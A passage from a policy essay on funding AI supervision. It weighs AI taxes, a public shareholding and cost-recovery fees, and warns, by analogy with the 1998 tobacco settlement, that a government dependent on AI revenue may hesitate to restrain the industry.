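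The companies have been more willing to discuss taxes in general than to endorse a particular one, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would say whether it supported the bills in Congress. Part of the industry is spending money to oppose state rules. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. It campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic has given $20 million to a rival group that supports AI regulation.

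Free-market groups object to nearly every large proposal. The Cato Institute opposes taxes on AI. Adam Thierer of R Street told Reason that Sanders's bill, which would make the government half-owner of the companies it regulates, was "the most hideous form of crony capitalism". Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation told Bloomberg Tax that a special tax on AI would hurt innovation and competitiveness and that consumers would end up paying it. He would rather extend value added tax to digital services it does not currently cover. Douglas Holtz-Eakin of the American Action Forum expects existing taxes on income and consumption to be enough, because he doubts that AI will displace workers too fast for the government to respond.

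These objections are serious against a new tax meant to replace lost wages, but much weaker against a fee that takes 0.02 per cent of revenue. An ordinary consumption tax could not replace the fee, because it would make supermarket customers pay for supervising laboratories. A consistent free-market critic might prefer the fee to general taxation, because the companies that make supervision necessary would pay for it. A stronger objection would be that an agency with a guaranteed income will look for more things to regulate.

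### When the government needs the money

A government that relies on AI revenue may become reluctant to restrain AI. American states faced a similar conflict over cigarettes. In 1998 the large tobacco companies agreed to pay the states more than $200 billion over 25 years, in annual amounts that depended partly on cigarette sales. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal against a verdict. The company warned that it might go bankrupt and miss its next payment to the states. To protect their budgets, attorneys general from many other states asked the court to reduce the bond, even though their states had once sued the company.

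A large AI tax could have the same effect. If the tax raised $20 billion a year and a pause on new models cut AI sales by 10 per cent, the treasury would lose $2 billion a year during the pause. The finance ministry would want strong evidence before agreeing to a pause, and evidence about a new danger is usually weak at first.

A public shareholding would also give voters a direct financial interest in the companies' share prices. Reason reports Sanders's estimate that his fund could hold $7 trillion of shares. Paying out 5 per cent a year would come to $350 billion, or roughly $1,000 for each American. If a safety rule permanently lowered the value of the shares by a tenth, everyone's payment would eventually fall by about $100 a year. Reason objects that the fund would need profitable companies while the directors representing it would have to put public interests ahead of a company's finances.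 This duty offers some protection against dependence on profits, but it binds only those directors, and members of Congress would still hear from voters whose payments had shrunk.

Cost recovery limits the problem because the government makes no surplus from it. If a pause cut sales by 10 per cent and the testing budget stayed at $90 million, the rate would rise from 0.020 to about 0.022 per cent of revenue and the income would not change. A pause might increase the income, since testers would have more to investigate and could recover the extra cost.

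The institution would still depend on fees from developers. If it recommended a permanent ban on frontier models and the legislature agreed, it would lose those fees and most of its staff could lose their jobs. A promise of public funding for several years after a ban would make that recommendation easier to give. Cost recovery also can't remove the government's larger financial interest in the industry, which comes from ordinary taxes on AI companies, their employees and their shareholders.
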